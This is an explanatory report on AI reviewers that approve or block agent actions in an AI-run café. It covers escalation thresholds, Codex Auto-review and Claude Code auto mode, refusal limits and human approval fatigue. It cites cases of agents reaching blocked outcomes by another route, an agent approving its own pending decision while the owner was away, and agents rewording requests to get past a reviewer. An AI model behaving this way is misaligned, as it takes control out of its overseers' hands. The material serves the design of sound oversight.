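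These formulas treat each escalation separately, but a person who answers hundreds of them gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored 125 agent actions with a language model and counted a catastrophic missed harm as 50 times worse than a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total loss was to escalate almost everything. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 cases and less reliable with each one after that. When this reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only 64% of all actions. The simulation assumes the fatigue instead of measuring it, and the actions were mostly hard cases, so the percentages mean little outside it. But it shows that a company setting the escalation threshold for payments has to count the other decisions that reach the same person.

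### Who should apply the threshold

A company could put these costs in the reviewer's instructions and let the reviewer decide, or ask the reviewer only for p and have code compare p with the threshold. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on software changes. It used 360 reported problems in public projects, each with one proposed fix that had passed its tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers estimated the chance that each fix was bad.

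In the main comparison, the reviewers saw the same fix and the same evidence under two assumptions about how bad each kind of error was. In one, both kinds were equally bad, so the threshold was 50%. In the other, accepting a bad fix was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, so the threshold was 1/11, or 9.1%. These assumptions have no bearing on whether a fix works, so the reviewers' estimates should have stayed the same, but they moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the movement was clearly larger than that.

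In a controlled part of the study, three of the four reviewers reported lower risk on average after learning that bad fixes were expensive, and the fourth's estimates hardly changed. The direction of this shift is more worrying than its size. Mistral's model often copied the threshold from its instructions and reported it as its risk estimate.

The table shows the average penalty per pair of fixes, where rejecting a good fix adds 1 and accepting a bad one adds 10. A reviewer that rejected everything would average 1.

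| Reviewer | Reviewer decides, knowing the 10:1 costs | Code applies the 10:1 threshold to estimates made under equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 1.08 |

Every reviewer given the high costs did worse than a rule that rejects everything. GPT-5.5 did worst, although its estimates were the most accurate of the four when the researchers asked only for risk. Using the estimates from the equal-cost prompt instead removed most of the excess loss, but mainly because it meant rejecting nearly everything.

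Kudum and colleagues also built a system that separates estimating risk from deciding whether to accept a fix. The reviewer estimates risk without being given any costs, a second model adds its own score, and code combines the two and applies the threshold. At equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of the fixes and did better than rejecting everything, but at a cost ratio of 10:1 it accepted none.

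That result depends heavily on half of all fixes in the test being bad. To accept a fix at 10:1, the system needed evidence favouring a good fix by more than ten to one, which the models couldn't provide. If one in a hundred of a café's payments were harmful, the average payment would already be below the 2.4% threshold, and the reviewer would need evidence that made harm about two and a half times as likely to block it. Nobody has run the test on payments, but the danger of mixing costs into the estimate seems more likely to carry over to them than the rejection of everything.

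In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave models decisions on hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, and asked them whether to act or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%, and neither a model's size nor its design predicted it. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for escalating, stating the penalties and allowing more reasoning raised the share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1% for GPT-5-mini and from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. Stating the penalties alone barely helped Qwen3.5-9B.

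These prompts, by contrast, stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. After training on worked examples, the Qwen model got almost every case right with that figure in the prompt and about 84% without it. A few lines of code can do the same arithmetic without training. Estimating the accuracy is the hard part, and Kudum and colleagues' results are a reason to ask for that estimate before the reviewer sees any costs.

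### Blocking rights by type of decision

Few companies can estimate p precisely enough to apply a 2.4% threshold to each decision. Telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk takes hundreds of past payments, and a café may make only a few large ones a year. It is more practical to assign blocking rights to whole classes of decision and use the formula to help judge which classes need a low threshold.

L depends most on reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each. An agent may act on its own if the action has no effect, and may take a fully restorable action if it notifies someone afterwards. If the company can make good the action at a known cost, the agent should ask first or use a pre-approved budget. If recovery would need a person or an outside process, the agent should ask each time. It should never take an irreversible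 action on its own authority.

An action counts as restorable only if the company has a full record of the earlier state and can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo button does not by itself meet any of these conditions. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had worked on the file after the copy was saved.

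The verdict also depends on the size of the commitment, its effect on outsiders, its legality, and whether the principal has authorized the agents to make it. The table applies all five considerations to a business like the café.

| Decision | Usual verdict | Reviewer's power | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine purchases from listed suppliers | Allow | Block | Small sums, and the café can often return or use the goods |
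| Discounts and refunds | Allow | Block | The sums are small, and asking a person costs more than a mistaken block |
| First payment to a new supplier | Escalate | Block or escalate | The money is hard to recover if the account belongs to someone else |
| Contracts | Escalate above a set total cost | Block or escalate | They commit the company to an outsider for the whole term |
| Hiring and dismissing people | Escalate | Block or escalate | The decision affects someone's livelihood, and employment law applies |
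| Disclosing private data | Block, unless the principal has approved both data and recipient | Block | Nobody can recall it |
| Deleting records | Allow with a tested backup, otherwise escalate | Block or escalate | Only the backup makes it reversible, and the law may require the records |
| Legal filings | Escalate | Block or escalate | The agent makes a formal statement in the company's name |
| Strategy | Escalate | Advise | The choice depends on what the principal wants |
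| Changes to the oversight rules | Block | None; the gate stops them | An agent with this power could remove every other limit |

A reviewer should measure a contract's size by its cost over the whole term. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 in the first year, which is more than a one-time $25 purchase, and it continues until someone cancels it.

The formula sets the threshold too high for hiring and dismissal if L includes only the company's own losses. When an agent unfairly dismisses a barista, for example, most of the loss falls on the barista. The principal can add harm to others to L, but it is simpler to require a person's approval for all hiring and dismissal decisions. Legality needs similar treatment, since under the formula a fine would otherwise be one more cost to weigh against the benefits of breaking the law.

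A decision's class can depend on the circumstances, as it does with deletion. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a system that saves the earlier state before any destructive action so that the company can restore it. If no one else has changed the records since, a mistaken deletion takes a few minutes of work to undo, whereas without the saved copy the same command could destroy a year of accounts.

Companies will also disagree about which class an action belongs in. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools that agents use. Only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft classes, and 67 were stricter. The disagreements were often about assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change, so a company should write down its assumptions beside the class it assigns.

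### Absolute prohibitions

A reviewer should block some actions whatever reason the planner gives. The clearest cases are actions that are unlawful or that the principal has ruled out. The same rule makes sense when the possible loss is so large that no reviewer can judge whether the risk is low enough. If L is $1 million and B is $300, the threshold is 0.03%, and a model can't reliably tell a 0.02% risk from a 0.04% one.

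Companies that use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give its reviewer "hard deny" rules, which no user request can lift, and "soft deny" rules, which a user can lift by asking for the exact action. A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. The built-in hard rule blocks sending private code or secrets outside the company.

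Both kinds of rule are sentences that a model interprets, so the model can fail to recognise a case. Claude Code therefore also has permission rules that block an action before the model considers it, and an administrator can set these so that nothing overrides them. But a permission rule that matches particular wording can miss the same command written differently.

The café would need both code and a reviewer that reads what Mona writes. Code can refuse every proposal to edit the gate's own rules. Mona also wrote to officials under an employee's name twice, and only a reviewer could enforce a ban on that. The ban would still have to allow no exceptions, because Mona had a plausible reason each time.

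A reviewer also can't enforce a prohibition on actions it never sees. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for the company's Codex agent. The reviewer is meant to stop leaks of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of permanent damage. But it sees only actions that would cross the sandbox's limits or that otherwise need approval. If the sandbox lets the agent delete files in a folder, the agent can delete them without review.

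Authorisation can change the verdict on a risky action unless the action is banned outright. OpenAI has the same reviewer approve low-risk requests automatically, and high-risk ones only when the user has given enough authorisation. After a refusal, the user can approve one more attempt, but the reviewer may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that class of action.

### Limits on running totals

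A limit on each action doesn't stop small actions from adding up to a violation. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 on a purchase without approval and up to $250 in a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The agent may not be trying to avoid the limit, as it could have run out of three things on the same day.

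A gate can fix this by keeping a running total and checking each purchase against it. The formula, like the $100 limit, doesn't account for the total when it is applied to each transaction separately. At a 5% chance of harm, a single $40 refund is easy to allow. But if one customer has already had 50 such refunds, the reviewer should consider the $2,000 total.

The timing of the check matters too. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that refers any applicant with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds $75,000, which puts the total over the limit, but nobody checks again. The café's gate would avoid this by running a second time just before execution, as long as it recalculates the total rather than reusing the earlier result.

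It should also calculate the total from the original records. In another of their insurance examples, an application with three or more irregularities must go to a senior person. One application has four irregularities, but agents in turn correct an address, merge a duplicate and decide that a discrepancy is too small to matter. The final check counts only one irregularity and lets the application through. Each agent did its own job, but together they made a decision that belonged to the senior person.

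Totals also depend on knowing which transactions belong together. If one supplier appears under two names, each name gets its own allowance. The café could group payments by bank account as well as by name, which would help but wouldn't catch a supplier with two accounts. A daily limit of $250 still allows $7,500 in 30 days, so the café also needs a monthly limit. Kurady and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how often these problems occur, although Khan's catalogue of budget overruns suggests that totals fail in practice.

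*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, combines several of these limits. Code checks the size of each payment, whether the recipient is on a list, whether this is the agent's first payment under the policy, and whether the payment would take the total over a limit. A payment that no policy permits goes to review. If an agent has several policies, only one has to permit the payment, so a forgotten policy with a high limit can let through a payment that a stricter policy would not permit.

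### Where a reviewer should only advise

A blocking right works best when people can agree afterwards on whether an action was harmful. Strategic decisions rarely meet this condition. If the planner proposes opening the café in the evenings, the owner may not know for a year whether it was a good idea, and even then won't know how the alternative would have gone. Nobody can sensibly estimate p for such a proposal. Letting a reviewer block these proposals would also favour whatever the café already does, because carrying on as before requires no proposal.

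Much of the disagreement about risk is about how much risk to accept. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one concerned with compliance. The model rated 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. A company can choose either attitude, but the principal should make that choice because the principal bears the losses.

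For strategy, therefore, the reviewer should attach its objections to the proposal and let a person decide. People do seem to exercise judgement at this level. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. On smaller matters of taste, such as the wording of a menu or which of two affordable teas to stock, the reviewer can advise the planner without involving anyone else.

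### How Paperclip's approvals compare

Paperclip has approvals for hiring, strategy and budget stops, plus a general request that an agent can make about anything else. Only the user can approve or reject these. Other agents in the company can comment, so an AI reviewer can advise on these decisions but can't block them. For strategy, this matches the table.

Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires* shows that a company setting turns approval of new agents on or off. Adding an agent is easier to reverse than hiring a person, so the better reason to require approval is the authority a new agent gets from its own budget and tools.

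The biggest difference concerns spending. Paperclip's *Human control at agent speed* advertises that all external actions can require sign-off, including emails, published posts and spending over a threshold. For purchases, Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* tells the user to write a rule in the agent's own instructions, and the agent is expected to stop and ask. The sample rule covers one-time spending of $25 or more, any new subscription, any payment to an unlisted supplier and any change of model that more than doubles the price per unit of text.

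These categories are sensible, and the subscription rule catches a $20 monthly charge that would otherwise be missed. But no code checks whether the agent obeys. Paperclip acknowledges that a model can bypass the rule by ignoring its instructions, and it recommends a budget cap as a second safeguard. The cap gives a warning when 80% of the budget is spent and stops work at 100%, after the money has gone. Jing's instructed models let through most of the dangerous operations they judged, so the café shouldn't rely on this arrangement for a $12,000 payment.

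The $25 limit is also very low once the owner's time is counted. Suppose 1% of purchases are harmful and each of those wastes its full price. If each escalation costs $15, asking an owner who catches every harmful purchase saves money only on purchases above $1,500. For an owner who catches 13.6% of them, that threshold rises to about $11,000. A new user may still want a low limit for the first few weeks to see what the agents buy.

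### Pre-approval instead of review

Austin Vernon (2024), in *Integrating AI Agents into Companies*, argues that companies should move away from reviews altogether. Vernon says people rely on reviews because writing complete requirements in advance takes too long and the requirements are often wrong, but an AI agent can write them in minutes. Work that meets the agreed standard could then go ahead without waiting for approval, while the company introduces changes gradually and watches for an unusual number of errors. Vernon's main concern is speed, since an agent that finishes a day's work in minutes loses most of that advantage if it then waits days for approval.

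This argument implies that B in the formula is larger for an AI-run company than for an ordinary one, and it has some force. If delay raised the cost of a false block on the supplier payment from $300 to $3,000, the threshold would rise from 2.4% to 20%. The reviewer should then let many more payments through, but it should still block one that looked 30% likely to be fraudulent.

Pre-approval works well for refunds. If a $40 refund has a 5% chance of being a loss, the average loss is $2, and the café makes enough refunds for a later check to reveal a pattern. If refunds for cold coffee triple in a week, the owner can change the rule without having lost much money.

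Surveillance works much less well for the espresso machine, because the money has gone by the time the fraud is found, and the café makes too few payments of this kind for an unusual number of errors to show up. Paying in stages helps a little. The café could send a $500 deposit and phone the supplier on a number it already trusts to check that the money arrived. With only $500 at risk, the threshold for blocking the deposit would be 37.5%. But a dismissal can't be tried on a small scale first, and sending even one customer's records to test a new recipient would already be a leak.

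Irreversibility alone can't determine which decisions a reviewer should be able to block, however. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible external actions, such as sending emails. Mona's work consists largely of emails, and a person who had to approve each one would be doing much of Mona's job. Most of those emails could do little harm, so their L is small even though nobody can unsend them. Waghmare and Sufi likewise warn that reversibility doesn't replace a judgement of severity.

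A standing approval can cover a large, irreversible payment if it is narrow enough. The owner might approve a year's rent in advance, as one fixed monthly payment to one account. The gate would issue a separate single-use permit for each payment and refuse a thirteenth. Because the owner has already made the decision, code only has to check that each payment matches it. The espresso machine doesn't qualify, because the owner has never dealt with the supplier.

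Vernon's essay proposes giving agents "stop work authority", which Toyota gives its factory workers, so that any agent can halt the work when its uncertainty passes a threshold. This is close to a right to block, though the agent doing the work would have it as well as its reviewer. Vernon adds that people must be ready to respond to a stop within seconds or minutes. A large company could staff a team for this, but at a café with one owner, an agent that stops at midnight will wait until morning.

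## What the reviewer is shown and what follows a refusal

An AI reviewer can judge a decision only from what it is shown, and a refusal helps only if the working agent responds to it sensibly. The two best-documented reviewers in daily use are OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex and Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code. Each replaces a person who would otherwise approve an agent's commands one by one. Commands are easier to judge than contracts, but a café setting up its own reviewer would face most of the same design choices.

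### What each reviewer sees

When Codex needs to do something its sandbox doesn't allow, such as reach a blocked website, it sends a request to a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether that action should run. OpenAI gives this reviewer the exact request and a shortened transcript of the session. The transcript contains the user's messages, the updates the working agent has shown the user, and relevant tool calls with their results. The reviewer rarely looks up anything else, though it may do so if it changes nothing.

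An early version of the reviewer's code, *Add guardian approval MVP*, shortened the transcript by fixed rules. It kept every user message, because those contain the authorisation, and up to 40 of the most recent other entries. Conversation and tool records had separate allowances of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so long tool output couldn't displace the user's instructions. But if the user's own messages exceeded their allowance, the reviewer received the request with no transcript. OpenAI is still adjusting these allowances. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change on 18 November that reserves room for certain tool results.

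Claude Code's reviewer is shown less. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent also reads. It doesn't get tool results, with a few exceptions. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether any exists and passes the result to the reviewer.

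| Material | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |
| Earlier actions | Relevant tool calls | Tool calls, except read-only lookups |
| Results of those actions | Yes, shortened | No, apart from facts the software adds |
| Written policy | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's written policy contains fixed instructions for the reviewer on how to work out what a command really does and whether the user has authorised it. A company can add its own sentences about what it trusts, what to block and which exceptions to make. Any destination not on the trusted list counts as external. A café's list might name its wholesalers, its bank accounts and the payroll firm allowed to receive staff records.

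Anthropic doesn't let the reviewer read these settings from the project folder the agent works in, because a file there could then add exceptions. A café should likewise keep the reviewer's policy where the planner can't change it.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the reviewer blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude decides that the condition has been met. But Anthropic doesn't store these limits as rules. The reviewer looks for them in the transcript each time, so a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Luna lost track of its attendance policy in a similar way. An owner who tells the planner to sign no contracts until she returns from holiday should also put that rule in the gate.

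### Why the agent's reasoning stays out

Anthropic withholds the working agent's words from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. An agent trying to finish its task may argue persuasively that the user has implicitly approved an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that including the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The reviewer caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

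Codex withholds only the agent's private reasoning from its reviewer, which still reads the agent's visible updates, so the agent has some opportunity to argue for its actions. OpenAI relies more on the reviewer having a different job from the agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. A reviewer with no task to complete should be under less of this pressure, but reading the agent's private reasoning would bring some of it back.

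One drawback of withholding this material is that the reviewer may not know where a detail came from. If the user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found that ID in a database or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because outsiders can plant instructions in tool results. Making the agent state details explicitly partly solves the problem. Claude Code's reviewer blocks certain deletions when the target's name appears only in earlier output, and the agent can try again with the exact location written into the command. Similarly, a payment form should contain the full account number instead of "the usual account".

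A reviewer that doesn't see the planner's reasoning also loses evidence of intent. That reasoning might show that the planner has confused two suppliers, or is pursuing something its principal would forbid, even when the payment looks ordinary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its aims could submit a request that looks harmless. Both companies recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning in addition to the review. A café could have a separate monitor that reads the planner's reasoning and can raise an alarm but can't approve anything.

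A café couldn't withhold tool results from its reviewer as Anthropic does, though. A reviewer can usually judge a command from its text, but to judge a contract it has to read text that an outsider wrote. The early Codex code told the reviewer to treat the whole transcript as untrusted evidence, not as instructions. The café could do the same, and have ordinary code fetch the contract so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the planner's summary. The planner's stated purpose can stay on the form as a claim for the reviewer to check against the records.

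Delegation makes authorisation harder to judge. When Claude hands part of a job to another agent, that agent sees Claude's instruction as a message from the user, so a reviewer watching only the second agent would conclude that the user had authorised the task. Anthropic has the reviewer check the task before the handoff, while it is still recognisable as Claude's own choice, and check the second agent's actions when the work comes back. In an AI-run company, most instructions come from other agents. If Mona told a purchasing agent to sign a lease, the reviewer would need to see what the owner had asked for as well as Mona's instruction.

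### A quick filter, then a slower judgement

Auto mode reviews actions in two stages. First, a reviewer model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it allows then run. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Claude Code now uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer by default, whatever model the working agent runs on.

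The arrangement saves money because most actions need only the short answer. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full process blocked 0.4%. If all 10,000 had been harmless, the slower stage would have examined about 850 and released about 810. Both stages read the same text apart from the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first's processing.

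The second stage can only release actions the first flagged, so it can't catch anything the first missed. It also releases some actions it shouldn't, which raised the share of missed harms on 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. That increase may be acceptable when there are thousands of small actions a day to review. A café signs few contracts, so it would gain almost nothing from filtering them quickly, and it could send every contract the cautious first stage flags straight to the owner.

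### What the agent receives after a refusal

When Auto-review refuses an action, it gives the agent its reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues found that, inside OpenAI, Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. In their illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask in the other 3.

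The ban on reaching the same outcome another way matters more than the ban on repeating the action. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A rule against retrying the first upload would not have prevented the second attempt, because it was a different action.

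Claude Code gives its agent a similar instruction but usually less explanation. Since version 2.1.208, the reason given in most sessions has been the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". A written explanation helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it also helps an overeager agent reword its next request to avoid the objection. For the café, a reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to name the rule and any missing document, but not say how close the decision was.

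Returning a refusal to the agent also makes false blocks less disruptive. If every false block ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% would make long jobs impractical. When the agent can continue, a false block usually leads to one extra attempt.

### When repeated refusals stop the agent

An agent with unlimited attempts could keep trying until the reviewer makes a mistake, so both systems limit the number of refusals. Within a turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user, Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive refusals or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three consecutive refusals or 20 in a session.

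In both systems, an approved action resets the count of consecutive refusals, so each needs a second limit. Claude Code limits total refusals, while Codex limits refusals within a moving window of 50 reviews. An agent whose every sixth request was refused would have at most nine refusals in any 50 reviews, so Codex would never interrupt it, but Claude Code would stop it after about 120 reviews. Claude Code's limit can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would accumulate after about 5,000 reviews, but most of them would have dropped out of Codex's window by then.

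False blocks also tend to come in groups. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks some fact about the company's systems, and the same gap affects every request that depends on that fact. Three false blocks in a row are therefore much more likely than they would be if 0.4% of harmless actions were blocked at random. For example, a café that changed wholesalers without updating the trusted list would have repeated orders to the new wholesaler blocked.

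An unattended run has no user to go back to. Claude Code used to end such a run when it reached a limit, but now it leaves the action blocked and lets the agent continue its other work. This suits a company, since a dispute over one purchase shouldn't halt the payroll, but it means that reaching the limit no longer stops the run. The company would need to notify someone and prevent further attempts at the blocked decision.

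### A one-time override

A user who disagrees with Auto-review can open a list of up to ten recently refused actions and approve one. OpenAI limits the approval to one retry of that exact action in the same context. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which is shown a marker of the user's approval but can still refuse.

The second review, after the user has decided, keeps a quick click from cancelling a prohibition that the company meant to be absolute. It also lets the reviewer notice anything that has changed since the refusal. For a payment, that might be an email from the supplier saying that its account has been hacked.

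### Why silence is not consent

A review can also end without a verdict, because the model takes too long or returns an answer that the software can't read. The early Codex code allowed 90 seconds and then treated the action as refused, with the highest possible risk score. Codex now distinguishes a timeout from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the action still doesn't run. Claude Code also denies an action when its reviewer returns no usable verdict.

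Keeping timeouts separate from refusals is useful because an agent should change its plan after a refusal but may only need to ask again after a timeout. Neither gives the agent permission to act. A missing answer gives no information about whether the action is safe, and if silence counted as approval, the decisions that took longest to review would be the most likely to go through unreviewed. An agent could also get actions approved by submitting more than the reviewer could read in time.

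Grove (2026), in *My AI agent auto-approved its own decision, then another agent executed it*, describes what can happen when nobody is there to answer an approval request. Grove is one of the agents in a small business whose owner goes by RJ. The business ran an unattended work cycle twice a day. During one cycle, Rocky, the chief-of-staff agent, found a pending decision to email three clinics for testimonials. Rocky was supposed to request approval and wait for RJ, but approved the decision itself. Mariano, the sales agent, then sent four emails from the company's address, and RJ found out afterwards.

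This approval also went through because the person who should have given it was absent, although no timer had expired. Rocky's instructions included "take concrete actions, don't ask permission", which made approving the decision look like part of its job. Grove says the emails were professional and went to suitable clients, so the harm was small. The account comes from an AI agent describing its own business, and RJ didn't review it before publication, so the details deserve some caution.

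The business responded by putting the approval check inside the email tool, which now blocks emails from RJ's accounts unless they have explicit approval. It also gave Mariano standing permission for routine sales follow-ups, so fewer decisions have to wait. Standing permission differs from silence because the owner has chosen in advance what it covers.

### A blocked supplier contract

Suppose the café pays $1,000 a month for coffee beans, and on Monday a new roaster offers the same beans for $900 a month on a 12-month contract. The offer closes at 5 p.m. on Friday. The planner proposes to sign. The contract commits the café to $10,800, so the owner must approve it even if the reviewer has no objection.

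The reviewer receives the proposal form, the full contract, the current supplier's terms, the written policy and the owner's messages on the subject. In the only relevant message, the owner asks the planner to find cheaper beans. The reviewer notices that the contract renews for another year unless the café cancels 90 days before it ends. It blocks the proposal because the owner asked for a lower price and never mentioned a commitment that could last two years.

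In its refusal, the reviewer should identify the renewal clause and tell the planner that it is not allowed to get the same commitment another way, such as by splitting the contract into two smaller ones or having another agent sign it. The planner could ask the roaster to remove the clause, buy one month's beans without a contract, or ask the owner to decide. A revised contract would go through the gate and the reviewer again as a new proposal.

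If the roaster won't remove the clause, the planner has to reach the owner before Friday. If the owner usually replies within a day, the planner should send the question by Thursday afternoon, along with the deadline and the cost of missing it. The planner can also ask the roaster for more time, which doesn't commit the café to anything. If the owner hasn't answered by 5 p.m. on Friday, the café doesn't sign. It gives up at most $1,200 in savings over the year but avoids a $10,800 commitment that nobody approved.

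The planner and the reviewer could also get stuck. For example, the reviewer might want a final delivery schedule before approving the contract, while the roaster will provide one only after the café signs. The planner couldn't solve this by rewording. After three refusals, the café should stop work on the contract and send the owner all three versions with the reviewer's reasons. It should count refusals for each contract separately. If it counted consecutive refusals, as Codex and Claude Code do, an approved milk order between two attempts would reset the count, and 50 reviews might cover several weeks of the café's business.

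If the owner reads the clause and accepts it, her approval covers only that version of the contract and can be used only once, like her approval of the espresso machine payment.

Once the café has signed, the contract will renew unless someone cancels it in time. If the planner proposes to cancel and nobody answers, treating silence as a refusal commits the café to another $10,800. The safest solution is to decide on cancellation when signing. The owner could approve a cancellation notice then, for the planner to send 100 days before the contract ends unless she withdraws it. The notice would go out on time even if she were away.

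## How often AI reviewers catch harmful actions, compared with people

Measuring an AI reviewer requires both its miss rate and its false-block rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. AI reviewers miss far fewer harmful actions than people do when the danger is obvious. They do much worse when a harmful action looks ordinary and nobody has told them the limits, which is probably the case for many bad business decisions.

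### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment, approving or rejecting its commands one at a time. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

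Anthropic reports that 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 commands that the testers had rejected.

Those figures also show that a second check by a person would have added little. The reviewer let 116 harmful commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. Letting either the reviewer or a person stop a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have required asking a person about every command.

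The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulation relied on an assumed decline of this kind. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. If the decline is real, there is little point in escalating the $12,000 espresso machine payment to an owner who has already answered 50 requests, because escalating it is never worthwhile when the catch rate is below about 5%.

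The 13.6% probably understates how carefully people guard their own money, because the testers had no stake in the code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gave no false-block rate for the same sessions, so the study can't show whether people or auto mode were better at telling safe commands from dangerous ones. Still, these problems can't fully explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant prompts don't make people safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run in auto mode.

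### Approval fatigue

People who must approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are harmless, so a user who approves them without reading is nearly always right, and reading carefully takes time without any visible benefit.

Approval prompts often leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, including a few of the same reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

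*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone trusts the agent. An owner who has approved Mona's last 200 orders may have checked very few of them.

Many users turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. So the alternative to an AI reviewer is often no review at all, and even a mediocre reviewer is better than that.

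Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Anthropic doesn't say why, but differences between the two would explain much of the gap. Users see a plan once per job, and it describes in ordinary language what they want done, while a permission prompt may be a line of code and the fortieth prompt that day. Users also reject plans because they would prefer something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions. The test with 1,053 people put dangerous commands only in single prompts, so it didn't measure how often people overlook a dangerous step in the middle of a long plan, which they might also do.

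### Auto mode's misses in real work

The 89% comes from commands that Anthropic chose because they were dangerous. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March is less favorable but closer to ordinary work, because it comes from actions Claude attempted in real sessions with employees. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, auto mode missed 5.7%.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to catch. The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the current rate may differ.

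In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A café's reviewer could make the same mistake if the owner wrote "sort out the milk supplier" and the planner proposed a two-year contract. Anthropic says it tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

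Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had been running Claude with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. It advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

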